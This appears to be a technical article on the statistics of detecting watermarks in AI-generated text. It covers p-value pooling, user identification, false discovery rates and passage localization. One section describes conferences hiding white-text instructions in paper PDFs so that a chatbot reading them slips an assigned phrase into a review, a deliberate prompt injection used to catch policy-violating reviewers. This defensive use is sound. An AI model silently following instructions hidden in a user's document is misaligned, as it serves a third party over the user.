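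A tester who has only p-values can convert them to e-values with a calibrator, which *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) defines as a nonnegative decreasing function whose integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. For example, the calibrator 1/(2√p) turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of only 5. When possible, the tester should calculate e-values directly from the matches.

None of these methods can correct the invalid p-values that a biased key produces, a problem Fernandez and colleagues describe. Summing z-scores reduces the error somewhat because the biases of independently drawn keys partly cancel, but taking the smallest p-value does not, because one biased key is enough to produce a false match.

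### When to pool and when to use the smallest p-value

Two examples show how much the choice of method matters. In the first, a provider embeds two keys in every text, and each gives a p-value of 0.01. In the second, a fact-checker tests ten keys from different sources. One gives a p-value of 0.00001, and the other nine each give 0.5, about what one would expect by chance. The table shows the combined p-value from each method, using equal weights and the calibrator above. For e-values, it shows one divided by the average e-value.

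| Method | Two keys, both at 0.01 | One key at 0.00001, nine at 0.5 | Dependence between keys |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Fisher | 0.001 | 0.018 | Must be independent |
| Stouffer | 0.0005 | 0.089 | Must be independent |
| Cauchy | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Approximate, best for small p-values |
| Averaged e-values | 0.2 | 0.061 | Any |
| Smallest p-value, Bonferroni | 0.02 | 0.0001 | Any |

In the first example, Fisher's p-value is 20 times lower than Bonferroni's because Fisher's method combines the evidence from both keys. In the second, it is about 180 times higher because the nine uninformative keys dilute the one strong result. Fisher's method would miss this match at a threshold of 1%, even though only about one in 10,000 texts with none of the ten marks would produce a p-value that low on any key.

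The Cauchy method behaves much like Bonferroni's because the few smallest p-values dominate its average. Long and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it is at least as powerful as the smallest-p-value test as the number of p-values grows without limit. When several keys give small p-values, the Cauchy method modestly strengthens the combined evidence, but far less than Fisher's method does.

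The two methods also require very different amounts of text. Suppose a passage carries two independent marks, and each raises the share of green tokens for its own key from 50% to 60%. To detect them 95% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%, a tester needs about 190 scored tokens when adding the two counts, and about 280 when using the smaller p-value with Bonferroni's correction. If the passage carries one such mark and the tester has ten candidate keys, the tester needs about 550 tokens with Bonferroni's correction and about 3,900 when adding all ten counts.

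Pooling therefore suits marks that a provider embeds together, while the smallest p-value suits a search for one mark among many. Some checks involve both situations. Suppose a fact-checker consults three providers, one of which embeds five keys in every text while the other two use one key each. The first provider should pool its five keys into one p-value, so that the fact-checker corrects for three tests instead of seven.

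### What a pooled match can support

A pooled match is evidence that the text carries at least one of the marks tested, but it does not show which one. This hardly matters if all the keys belong to one provider and occur together, because the claim is only that the provider's system marked the text. But if the keys belong to different providers or users, a pooled p-value cannot support a claim about any one of them.

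A combined p-value can be small even if no single key matches. If ten keys each give a p-value of 0.1, Fisher's combined p-value is about 0.0008. This result is suspicious if the text can carry at most one of the ten marks, since one mark would not lower all ten p-values. A more likely explanation is a fault that affects every key, such as a detector that counts repeated phrases many times.

The tester also has to choose the keys, weights and method before seeing any scores. If the tester looks at the z-scores first and picks the weights that give the highest weighted sum, a nominal false-positive rate of 1% becomes 2.7% with two independent keys and about 37% with ten, because more keys give more ways to favour those that happen to score well. Dropping low-scoring keys is the same mistake, since it gives them a weight of zero.

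Weights can vary from text to text if they are independent of the test scores, since Liu and Xie prove that their method remains valid with such random weights. This matters for TextSeal when a provider uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a faster draft component propose tokens that the main model accepts or replaces. TextSeal can mark accepted tokens with one key and replacements with the other, so the mix of keys depends on how many proposals the main model accepts. A provider can set the weights from the acceptance rate on other texts, or use equal weights for every text. If it tries several weights on the text under test and keeps the best result, it has to count each attempt as a separate test.

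A tester who can't decide between two methods can run both and double the lower p-value to account for running two tests. With Fisher's and Bonferroni's methods, this gives 0.002 in the first example and 0.0002 in the second, so both texts still match at 1%. TextSeal's detector does something similar when it looks for marked passages in a longer document. It tests the whole text, the best single window and the best group of windows, corrects the last two results for the searches that found them, and multiplies the lowest of the three p-values by three.

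## Naming the model, provider or user whose key matched

A tester who names a source can make two mistakes. The first, which family-wise corrections limit, is naming a source for a text that has no watermark. The second is detecting a real watermark but naming the wrong user, model or provider.

Suppose a company gives each of its 1,000 users a key, and a marked passage has 400 scored tokens. As in the earlier examples, about 60% of the tokens are green for the right key and 50% for any other key. The right key gets about 240 matches, give or take 10. A wrong key gets about 200, but the highest count among the 999 wrong keys is typically about 232. If the company always names the user whose key has the most matches, it will name the wrong user for about 23% of marked passages. It will also name a user for every unmarked text.

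The company does much better if it names the best-matching user only when the p-value is at most one in 100,000, the Bonferroni threshold. It then names the right user for about 40% of marked passages, the wrong user for fewer than 1%, and nobody for the rest. It names somebody for at most 1% of unmarked texts.

A match identifies a key, not an author. If two models share a key, no threshold can tell them apart. If provider A's model drafts an article and provider B's model rewrites it, the article may carry both watermarks, and the lower p-value shows only which watermark left more evidence. A user's key identifies an account, which several people may share.

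### The best match among N users

Fernandez and colleagues tested user identification in *Three Bricks* (2023). Their detector tries all N keys, picks the user whose key gives the lowest p-value, p, and corrects p for the number of keys tried using 1 − (1 − p)^N. It names that user only if the corrected value is below the threshold. They call naming the wrong user for a marked text a "false accusation", to distinguish it from a false positive on unmarked text.

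Separate keys would require a new set of random numbers for every user at every token. To save computing time, Fernandez and colleagues generate one list per token and give each user a copy that starts at a different place. This makes the users' scores slightly dependent, so multiplying p by N is the safer correction.

The simulation covered 1,000 users with 100 texts each, written by Guanaco-7B, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA. The texts averaged 149 tokens. The 10,000-user version added keys that no text carried. The table gives the share of marked texts for which the detector named the right user.

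| Users | Aaronson's method, one false positive in 1,000 | Green list, one in 1,000 | Aaronson's method, one in a million | Green list, one in a million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 72% | 77% | 56% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 73% | 51% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 68% | 46% | 55% |

Each tenfold increase in users lowers the rate of correct identification by four or five percentage points. That rate depends mainly on the threshold for each key. With 10,000 users and an overall false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the threshold is one in 10 million, and Aaronson's method identifies the right user 62% of the time. With ten users and an overall false-positive rate of one in a million, the threshold is the same, and the method does so 61% of the time.

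Fernandez and colleagues found no false accusations at an overall false-positive rate of one in a million. This was expected, since 100,000 marked texts should produce at most 0.1 matches with a wrong key at that rate. When the detector failed, it usually named nobody. A company should not expect to identify half its users from 149 tokens of ordinary prose, because these texts were unedited and the green-list watermark was much stronger than the one in the 1,000-user example above.

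### Testing marked text with the wrong keys

The limit on false accusations is based on the assumption that a text marked with one user's key looks unmarked when tested with any other key. A detector could have the right false-positive rate on human writing and still violate this assumption. The provider can check it by testing marked texts with keys that weren't used to mark them.

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) describes a watermark that is embedded in a model's weights and can be detected in its text. The method starts with GaussMark, which adds secret random noise to some of the weights, and then trains the model further to strengthen the mark. A provider could release several copies of a model, each with its own key, and use a match to tell which copy produced a text.

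In one experiment, text generated with one key was tested with ten others at a threshold of 1%. The match rates ranged from 0.8% to 1.4%, with an average of 1.18%. With 500 passages per key, each key produced between four and seven matches, where chance predicts five, give or take about two. Rates close to 1% are expected because each key is a list of more than 10 million random numbers, so the correlation between two independent keys is typically around 0.0003 or less.

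A company with 1,000 users needs a threshold of one in 100,000, and results from ten keys at 1% cannot show how often false matches occur at that threshold. The company can measure this by pooling results from wrong keys. If it tests each of 10,000 marked texts with the 999 keys that don't belong to that text, it runs about 10 million tests and should see about 100 false matches. A much higher number would mean that the keys interfere with each other or that some of them are bad.

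Wrong keys matter just as much when a tester reads the mark from a model's weights instead of from text. In *LineageMark*, Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) study marks that successive contributors leave in a shared model's weights. Each contributor embeds a 32-bit message, and the key determines which weights the tester adds and subtracts to read each bit. With a random wrong key, the tester should read each bit correctly about half the time. If the tester required at least 24 correct bits out of 32, a wrong key would pass about 0.35% of the time.

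### A general mark alongside the personal one

A company often only needs to know whether any of its users generated a text. If each text carries only a personal mark, the company still has to test every user's key to find out. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* examines what happens when a detector uses the best personal score both to decide whether the text is marked and to name the user.

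The study works with Aaronson's method, whose score averages 1 per token on unmarked text. If the text has T tokens, the company has K keys, and the detector reports a match when the highest average score reaches τ, the probability of a false positive is at most

1 − (1 − exp(T(τ(1/e − 1) + 1)))^K.

The exponential is an upper bound on the false-positive rate for one key, and the rest is the usual formula for K independent tests. With 200 tokens and a threshold of 1.65, the bound is about 0.018% for one key, 0.37% for 20 keys and 31% for 2,000.

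The real rates are far lower than this. The proof replaces ln τ with the larger τ/e. Without that replacement, the limit for one key in the example would be about one in 9 trillion, and even 2,000 keys would hardly ever produce a false match. The bound correctly shows that false positives increase with the number of keys, but a company should not use it to set a threshold.

The experiment used collections of texts in which the share of marked texts ranged from none to all. The next table gives averages over these collections for the usual method and a hybrid remedy. A verdict is fully correct if the detector labels an unmarked text as unmarked, or labels a marked text as marked and identifies the right key.

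| Keys | False positives, usual method | Fully correct, usual method | False positives, hybrid | Fully correct, hybrid |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 17.8% | 82.4% | 17.3% | 78.6% |
| 100 | 23.3% | 79.9% | 12.0% | 77.7% |
| 500 | 25.8% | 74.8% | 10.3% | 74.2% |
| 2,000 | 29.5% | 72.1% | 9.5% | 68.9% |

These false-positive rates are too high for any accusation, but they can be avoided even with many keys. The study picked its thresholds by trying a range of values on a separate set of texts, without fixing a false-positive rate in advance. Fernandez and colleagues kept the rate at one in a million with 10,000 users by using a stricter threshold, which missed more watermarked texts. A tester who adds keys must choose between more false positives and more missed texts.

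The remedy in *False Detection Problem* is to divide the tokens between two marks. At each position, a hash of the preceding tokens decides whether the next token carries a general mark, which is the same for all users, or the user's personal mark. The detector divides the tokens the same way. In the basic version, a single test of the general mark decides whether the text is marked, so the number of users does not affect the false-positive rate. The personal tokens are used only to choose which user to name. The hybrid version in the table also requires the best personal score to pass its own threshold.

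The general mark requires less text than personal marks alone with Bonferroni's correction once there are more than about 260 users. With the watermark from the running example and an even split of tokens, a company needs about 780 tokens to detect the general mark 95% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%. With personal marks alone, it needs about 710 tokens for 100 users and 860 for 1,000.

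Detecting the general mark does little to help name the user, because strong evidence that some user generated the text doesn't strengthen the evidence against any particular one. If a 400-token passage gives 200 tokens each to the general mark and the user's personal mark, the company will detect the general mark about 69% of the time. But if it then names the best match among 1,000 users, it will be right only about 35% of the time, because 200 tokens are too few to separate so many keys. Requiring the personal mark to pass a threshold of one in 100,000 would prevent most of the wrong names, but only about 6% of passages would pass.

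The divided design also lets a company answer the general question without testing any user's key, and so without learning which account wrote the text.

### Hidden messages are large families of keys

A hidden message of k bits has 2^k possible values, and a detector that looks for the best fit searches all of them. A 10-bit message has 1,024 candidates, and a 32-bit message has about 4.3 billion. If each message has its own unrelated pattern as strong as the one in the running example, the tester needs about 860 tokens for a 10-bit message, 1,310 for 20 bits and 1,820 for 32 bits. Each extra bit requires around 45 more tokens.

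Many schemes avoid scoring each message separately by using an error-correcting code, which represents each message by a longer string of bits, called a codeword, that is very different from the other codewords. The detector reads a string of bits from the text and finds the nearest codeword, so it can recover the message even if some words have changed. But unmarked text also yields a string of bits that has a nearest codeword. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which an earlier scheme with an error-correcting code flagged more than 90% of unmarked texts.

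Kim and colleagues' scheme divides the text into blocks of 31 tokens, and each token supplies one bit. A block carries a 6-bit message, so there are 64 codewords, and the decoder tolerates up to seven wrong bits. Each codeword therefore matches 3,572,224 of the 2³¹ possible bit patterns, and an unmarked block matches a codeword chosen in advance about 0.17% of the time. Accepting any of the 64 codewords raises that rate to 10.6%. Kim and colleagues accept only one designated codeword per block, but they try 11 alignments in case someone has added or deleted words, which raises the rate from 0.17% to about 1.8%.

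This calculation applies when the tester knows the message in advance. When the message is unknown, the detector decodes every block, takes the most common message as its guess, and counts how many blocks match that guess. This is a search over all 64 messages, and Kim and colleagues correct for it with a union bound, the argument behind Bonferroni's method. If a text has M blocks, the detector requires a share θ of them to match, and an unmarked block matches with probability p < θ, the false-positive rate is at most

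2^k × exp(−M × D), where D = θ ln(θ/p) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − p)).

The false-positive rate falls exponentially with the number of blocks, so it stays low for long texts even when multiplied by 2^k, but not for short ones. A 200-token text has only six full blocks, and the default rule in the experiments is to accept a text if a single block matches. For a known message, this gives a false-positive rate of about 10.4%. For an unknown message, the bound is 64 times 10.4%, which is far above 100% and so places no limit on the rate.

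A tighter bound would not remove the problem. Any block that decodes votes for some message, and if that message wins, the same block then counts as the match. About half of unmarked 200-token texts contain at least one block that decodes, even with only one alignment. The detector should therefore require more matches. With the exact binomial probability in place of the exponential, the bound is about 30% if two of the six blocks must match and 0.7% if three must.

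The measured false-positive rates for this code, with the same text length and alignments, were 8.5% and 11%, close to the 10.4% expected for a known message. For a shorter code with 15-token blocks, the same calculation gives 92%, and Kim and colleagues measured 93% and 94.5%. These experiments therefore seem to test a detector that is given the message in advance, and a tester who has to discover the message should expect more false positives under the one-match rule.

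### When exactly one key must match

In Aremu and colleagues' scheme, the provider picks one of several keys at random for each response, and the detector classifies a text by how many keys match. It tests every key, using Šidák thresholds for a family-wise error rate of 1%. It labels the text as not the provider's if no key matches, genuine if exactly one matches, and a forgery if two or more match.

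Any of these verdicts can be wrong by chance alone. With four keys, the threshold for each key is about 0.251%. The table assumes that the tests are independent, that a wrong key matches marked text as often as it matches unmarked text, and that the right key matches a marked text 95% of the time.

| Result | Unmarked text | Text marked with one key |
|---|---:|---:|
| No match ("not ours") | 99% | 4.96% |
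| Only the right key matches ("genuine") | not possible | 94.3% |
| Only a wrong key matches ("genuine") | 0.996% | 0.037% |
| Two or more keys match ("forgery") | 0.0038% | 0.71% |

Nearly all the errors on unmarked text are false "genuine" verdicts. A false "forgery" verdict happens only about once in 26,500 unmarked texts, because two keys have to match by accident. It happens about once in 140 genuine texts, because the right key already matches and only one more has to match by accident. Adding keys raises this rate only slightly, and it stays below 1% however many there are, because each key's threshold becomes stricter. The rate would be higher if false matches clustered in certain kinds of text.

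In the experiments, the detector accepted all genuine texts with one or two keys, but missed 2% with three keys and 3% with four. The missed texts include those where no key matched and those where too many did.

Ordinary use may be a more common cause of multiple matches. The provider picks a key at random for each response, so with four keys, a document that combines two answers has a 75% chance of containing two different marks. A document that combines four answers has about a 98% chance of containing at least two. If the pieces are long enough for the detector to find their marks, the rule will classify an honest compilation as a forgery. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the wording "multiple keys detected: requires review" instead of an accusation.

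### What a database search does to the evidence

Forensic scientists have argued for decades about how to present a match found by searching a database. Suppose police find a DNA profile at a crime scene that one unrelated person in a million would share. They compare it with a database of 100,000 people, and exactly one person matches. The dispute is over whether a court should hear that the probability of a chance match is one in a million, or something else.

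The US National Research Council, in its 1996 report *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence*, recommended multiplying the match probability, p, by the number of people in the database, N. The result here is

N × p = 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10%.

This is Bonferroni's correction. If the true source is not in the database, the search still has up to a 10% chance of producing a match.

The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly objected in the same year that the search does not weaken the case against the person who matched. It has also excluded 99,999 other people, any of whom might have been the source. In the simplest version of their argument, M people could have left the sample and all are equally likely beforehand. The likelihood ratio in favour of the matching person being the source is then

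(M − 1) / ((M − N) × p).

Testing only one person would have given a likelihood ratio of 1/p, or one million. With M = 1,000,000, the search raises it to about 1.11 million.

An extreme case illustrates Balding and Donnelly's position. If the database contained everyone on Earth and only one person matched, that person would have to be the source. Yet with a match probability of one in a billion, N × p would be 8, and judging the match by that figure would make it seem worthless.

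The two formulas are consistent because they concern different hypotheses. The first applies to the claim that the source is somewhere in the database. The odds of that claim start at 100,000 to 900,000, or 1 to 9, and the match multiplies them by 1/(N × p), or 10. The second applies to the claim that this particular person is the source. Those odds start at 1 to 999,999, and the match multiplies them by 1.11 million. Both calculations end at odds of about 1.11 to 1. The case against the person found by the search is weak because nothing else pointed to them, not because the search undermined the DNA evidence.

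The same distinction applies to a matched key. The company with 1,000 users has a threshold of one in 100,000 for each key and a 40% chance of detecting a marked passage. The Research Council's product, 1,000 times one in 100,000, is 1%, which is how often this search would name somebody if the text were unmarked. The company needs this figure to choose its threshold, and the people whose texts it tests need it to judge the procedure.

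Balding and Donnelly's approach instead measures how much the match should change our belief that user 417 generated the text. If the company tests only that user's key, a match is 0.4/0.00001, or 40,000, times as likely if user 417 generated the text as if they didn't. Suppose half of the texts the company examines come from its users, each equally likely to be the source. Before the test, the odds that user 417 generated the text are 1 to 1,999. A match raises them to about 20 to 1. If the company tests all 1,000 keys and no other key matches, the odds are about 25 to 1, so the wider search slightly strengthens the case. If a login record had already put the probability that user 417 generated the text at 10%, a match with that one key would raise the odds to about 4,400 to 1.

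The wider search helps less here than in the DNA case. The detector in this example misses 60% of marked passages, so the lack of a match is only weak evidence that a user didn't generate the text. The argument about a complete database also fails for watermarks, because even if a company tests every key it has ever issued and finds exactly one match, the text may still have come from a person or another company's model.

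Separating the search from the test avoids the dispute. A 1992 Research Council report advised investigators to find the suspect with one set of genetic markers and present the evidence from another. A watermark tester can similarly search for the best key in the first half of a text and test only that key on the second half. If the halves share no phrases, the second test needs no correction for the number of keys. Its p-value also needs to be accurate only at 1%, which is much easier to check than accuracy at one in 100,000.

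The split method has less power than the corrected test of the whole passage. With 1,000 users, it identifies the right user for about 24% of marked 400-token passages, compared with 40% for the corrected test. For 1,000-token passages, the figures are about 87% and 98%. As with any split test, a bad key may still favour the same phrases in both halves.

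## Screening many texts, or many passages of one text

A university that checks 10,000 essays will get some false flags even from a good detector. It could make the threshold strict enough that even one false flag would be unlikely, but it would then miss nearly all the marked essays. Many screeners would rather accept a few false flags, as long as most flags are right. They want to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false flags among all flags.

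### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

If a screener flags 20 essays and one of them is unmarked, the share of false flags is 5%. If the screener flags nothing, the share counts as zero. The false discovery rate is the average of this share over many repetitions of the whole screening. The family-wise error rate is stricter because it is the proportion of repetitions with at least one false flag, whether one flag in 20 is false or all of them are.

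In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for controlling the false discovery rate. The screener picks a target rate q, sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, and compares the i-th with a threshold of i × q/m. The screener then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold, and flags the corresponding text and every text with a lower p-value.

Suppose a teacher tests ten essays with one key and sets q at 5%.

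| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.21 to 0.87 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The fourth p-value exceeds its threshold, but the teacher still flags that essay because the fifth p-value meets its threshold. With a family-wise error rate of 5%, Bonferroni's and Holm's methods would both flag only the first three essays.

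At a threshold of t, ten unmarked essays would produce at most 10t false flags on average. At t = 0.025, that is 0.25 false flags, or 5% of the five flags the teacher gets. The procedure picks the most lenient threshold at which the estimated share of false flags stays within q.

The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent, and under some forms of positive dependence. *Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization* (Wang, Ma and Ma, 2026) notes that the procedure generally needs a further correction for arbitrary dependence. The usual correction divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 2.9 for ten tests and 9.8 for 10,000. With it, the teacher would flag only three essays. Essays by different students are probably close to independent unless they share passages, as when a whole class quotes the same poem. A biased key is a separate problem because it makes the p-values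 wrong.

Screeners who have e-values don't need to make assumptions about how the results for different texts depend on one another. Out of m texts, the e-BH procedure flags the k with the highest e-values, where k is the largest number for which each of those e-values is at least m/(qk). Each false flag adds 1/k to the share of flags that are false, and 1/k is at most q/m times that text's e-value. Since the e-value of an unmarked text has an expected value of at most one, the expected share of false flags is at most q.

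In *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) use e-BH to screen 500 texts at a time, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. About a fifth of the texts carry Aaronson's watermark. A text flagged alone would need an e-value of at least 5,000, but if the screener flags 100 texts together, each needs only 50. Their software reads one token at a time and uses the evidence so far to choose which text to read next. The screener can stop at any point and still meet the target. For the same number of tokens read, this method found substantially more of the marked texts than choosing texts at random.

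Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't help someone who tests one unmarked text with many keys. Every match is false, so the share of false matches is 100% if any key matches and zero if none does. The false discovery rate is the average of that share, so here it equals the probability of at least one match, which is the family-wise error rate. A tester who sets q at 10%, a common choice for the false discovery rate, therefore accepts up to a 10% chance of a false claim about that text. The procedure is also too lenient if the text does carry one mark. Once the right key has matched, the next-best key matches if its p-value is at most twice the Bonferroni threshold, although any second match would be false.

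### Screening 10,000 essays

Suppose 500 of the university's 10,000 essays carry a watermark, and the detector finds it in 80% of them at a per-key false-positive rate of 1%. It then correctly flags 400 essays and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 unmarked ones, so about 19% of all flags are wrong. A student facing an accusation needs to know this percentage, which the detector's 1% false-positive rate doesn't measure.

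Now suppose the 500 marks come from three providers, and the university tests every essay with all three keys at 1% each. The right keys still detect 400 marked essays. But each unmarked essay now has a 2.97% chance of matching at least one key, which produces about 282 false flags, or about 41% of all flags.

Dividing the threshold by three brings the false flags back to about 95, but it reduces power, from 80% to about 68% if scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in marked and unmarked essays. The university then gets 338 true flags, and about 22% of its flags are wrong.

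The table adds three stricter rules under the same assumption about scores. For the Benjamini-Hochberg rows, each essay's p-value is the lowest of its three, multiplied by three. The last row treats all 30,000 tests as one family.

| Rule | Threshold for each key | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One key, uncorrected | 1% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| Three keys, uncorrected | 1% | 400 | 282 | 41% |
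| Three keys, corrected for each essay | 0.33% | 338 | 95 | 22% |
| Three keys, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | about 0.036% | 208 | 10 | 5% |
| Three keys, Benjamini-Hochberg at 1% | about 0.0036% | 105 | 1 | 1% |
| Three keys, family-wise rate of 1% over all essays | 1 in 3 million | 18 | 0.01 | under 0.1% |

The family-wise rule finds only 18 of the 500 marked essays, which is why screeners look for a more lenient rule. If the essays were four times as long, the same family-wise rule would find about 457 of them.

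The share of wrong flags also depends on how common marked essays are. If only 1% of the essays carried a mark, one detector with a 1% false-positive rate would give 80 true flags and 99 false ones. The university does not know beforehand how many essays are marked, so it cannot predict the share of wrong flags at a fixed threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure adjusts the threshold to the results, making it stricter when fewer marked essays produce fewer low p-values. With three keys, a 5% target and 1% of essays marked, it would flag about 21 marked essays and one unmarked one.

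### What the average means for one student

A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over all flagged essays, and some flags are much more likely to be wrong than others. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% in the example, an essay that only just reaches the threshold has about a 16% chance of being unmarked. Essays with far lower p-values bring the average down to 5%.

The other texts in the batch also affect that student's risk. Suppose the university adds 500 essays known to be AI-written, all with very strong marks. All 500 are correctly flagged, which raises the number of false flags the procedure allows and loosens its threshold. False flags among the original essays rise from about 10 to 37, or about 12% of the flags on those essays, while false flags remain below 5% of all flags in the batch.

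False positives can also fall repeatedly on the same person. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about detectors that look for features of AI writing style. Such a feature may be rare on average, but a reviewer who naturally writes that way will be falsely flagged every time. A watermark key that happens to favour someone's habitual phrases can have the same effect.

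A false discovery rate of 5% seems acceptable if a teacher only uses flags to choose which essays to read first. If a flag leads directly to a penalty, the case for controlling the family-wise error rate over everyone tested is much stronger.

### Hidden instructions in peer review

Rao and colleagues designed a test of this stricter kind for scientific conferences that forbid reviewers to use language models. The organisers create their own mark, so they do not need the AI provider's key. They hide an instruction in each paper's PDF, for example in white text on a white page, to include a particular phrase in the review. A reviewer who uploads the PDF to a chatbot and pastes its answer into the review will usually submit the phrase too.

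The organisers draw the phrase at random for each review. Rao and colleagues tried made-up citations drawn from 109,989 combinations of surname and year, opening phrases drawn from a set of 1,200, and rare technical terms drawn from a set of 1,000.

The random phrase is the key, and every review gets a fresh one. A guarantee that holds on average over keys is enough, because no single bad key can affect the whole conference. The organisers also don't need to know how people write, because if a human-written review contains v of the W candidate phrases, it contains the assigned phrase with probability v/W.

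Bonferroni's method cannot work here because the p-values do not go low enough. The lowest possible p-value for one review is 1/W, or about 0.0000091 for the citations. With about 10,000 reviews and a family-wise error rate of 5%, the threshold is about 0.000005, so the organisers could never flag a review.

Rao and colleagues instead set one error limit, α, for all the reviews together. They count how many of the W candidate phrases appear in each review (v) and add up these counts, without looking at which phrase they assigned to which review. If the total is at most α × W, they flag every review that contains its assigned phrase. The chance of at least one false flag is at most the sum of v/W over all reviews, which is at most α. If the total is too high, they first discard some of the phrases or reviews that contribute most to it. Their proof assumes that people wrote all the reviews,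 but the bound also holds for the human-written reviews in a mixed batch, because the organisers draw each phrase independently.

They tested this on 10,022 reviews from the 2021 machine-learning conference ICLR and 28,028 from the 2024 conference. They added 100 AI-written reviews containing the assigned phrase to each set. The table gives the share of those 100 that the test flagged.

| Phrase | Limit on the family-wise error rate | Found among 2021 reviews | Found among 2024 reviews |
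|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Citation | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Citation | 0.1% | 92% | 92% |
| Opening phrase | 5% | 44% | 24% |
| Opening phrase | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| Technical term | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Technical term | 1% | 0% | 0% |

None of these tests produced a false flag. By contrast, when Rao and colleagues tested each review separately with a false-positive limit of 5%, the test using technical terms falsely flagged 0.48% of the 2021 reviews, or about 48 reviews. The citations did best because there were so many to choose from.

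Two sets of reviews are too few to confirm a family-wise error rate of 1%, since even a test with a rate of 10% would usually produce no false flags in either. The guarantee comes instead from the random choice of phrases. The detection rates exclude reviews in which the model did not follow the instruction, but this was rare for citations. With white text, the models included the citation about 98.6% of the time, and it remained after paraphrasing by another model in at least 94% of cases.

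### ICML's use of the test in 2026

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used a version of this method in 2026. The stricter of the two policies in its *LLM Policy* barred reviewers from using language models at any stage, except inadvertently in tools such as spelling checkers. On 18 March, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they had detected violations in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to this policy.

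The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without further review. These papers belonged to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", people named in a submission to review other papers. The organisers also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the mark.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about that many even if nobody had used a language model, so the case against these reviewers depends on a much lower error rate. ICML assigned each paper two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs. A human-written review that contained ten dictionary phrases would include 45 of those pairs, so its chance of containing the assigned pair by accident would be about 1 in 320 million.

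On 26 March, Agarwal and colleagues added that the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the strict policy was 0.0001. The update doesn't include their calculation, but the figure is plausible because the calculation above gives almost exactly that probability for 30,000 reviews with ten dictionary phrases each.

The figure covers only accidental matches. A reviewer might also find the hidden instruction and mention it, so someone checked every flagged review by hand. Agarwal and colleagues claimed only that the reviewers had used a language model at some point while composing their reviews, and made no judgement about quality or intentions. Most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in trials before the deadline, but the test probably missed many violations because the method was public for almost the entire review period and is easy to evade.

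A false flag would also have hurt innocent co-authors, because ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every submission that lists an offending reviewer as an author. If ICML had controlled only the false discovery rate, at 5%, it could have expected up to about 40 of its 795 flags to be false.

### Finding the marked passages

Long documents often mix human and AI writing. An editor who wants to know which paragraphs of a report carry a watermark has to test many passages. Picking passages for their high scores makes false matches more likely, as it does with WinMax, which keeps the highest-scoring window.

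Wei, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FissionGuard*, solve this by splitting the evidence from each token in two. The software converts the token's p-value to a z-score, z, and draws a random number, v, from the standard normal distribution. It uses (z + v)/√2 to find suspicious passages and (z − v)/√2 to test them. For an unmarked token the two numbers are independent, so the search gives no information about the outcome of the test. Each number carries a weaker signal than the original z-score.

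FissionGuard tests whether the marked share of a passage exceeds a chosen level, 25% by default. In a 100-token passage, up to 25 tokens could be marked without exceeding that level, so it removes the 25 strongest test values and tests the other 75. Each new passage gets a threshold that depends on earlier results. Wei and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate among reported passages within its target. They assume that the key's random numbers at unmarked positions are independent of one another and of the text. Repeated phrases violate this assumption unless the detector skips the repeats.

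The method was tested on documents of 4,096 tokens from two language models, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The measured rate was between 0.2% and 0.7%, and the reported passages covered 93% to 98% of the marked tokens. A detector that used the same evidence to find passages and to test them had a false discovery rate between 18% and 37%. This was partly because it tested only for the presence of a mark, but its rate was still 17% to 22% in simulations where the claim was only that a mark was present. Coverage would probably be lower for ordinary text, because the models ran at high temperatures, which make word choices more random and watermarks stronger.

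An editor may want to choose the passages rather than leave the choice to software. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum number of marked tokens for every possible selection from a document. All these minimums are correct at once with 95% probability, so the editor can look at the evidence, pick a passage, change its boundaries and combine it with others without further correction for multiple testing.

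The method converts each token's score to a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative if the token is unmarked. The sizes of these numbers suggest where marked tokens cluster, and the signs are the evidence that tokens are marked. In principle, the software tests every set of tokens for too many positive signs, though a shortcut makes this manageable. A set passes if it does not have too many, which means that all its tokens could be unmarked. To calculate the minimum number of marked tokens in a passage, the software finds the passing set that leaves out the fewest of the passage's tokens and counts those left out. The set of all unmarked tokens passes with at least 95% probability, and whenever it does, the minimums for all passages are correct.

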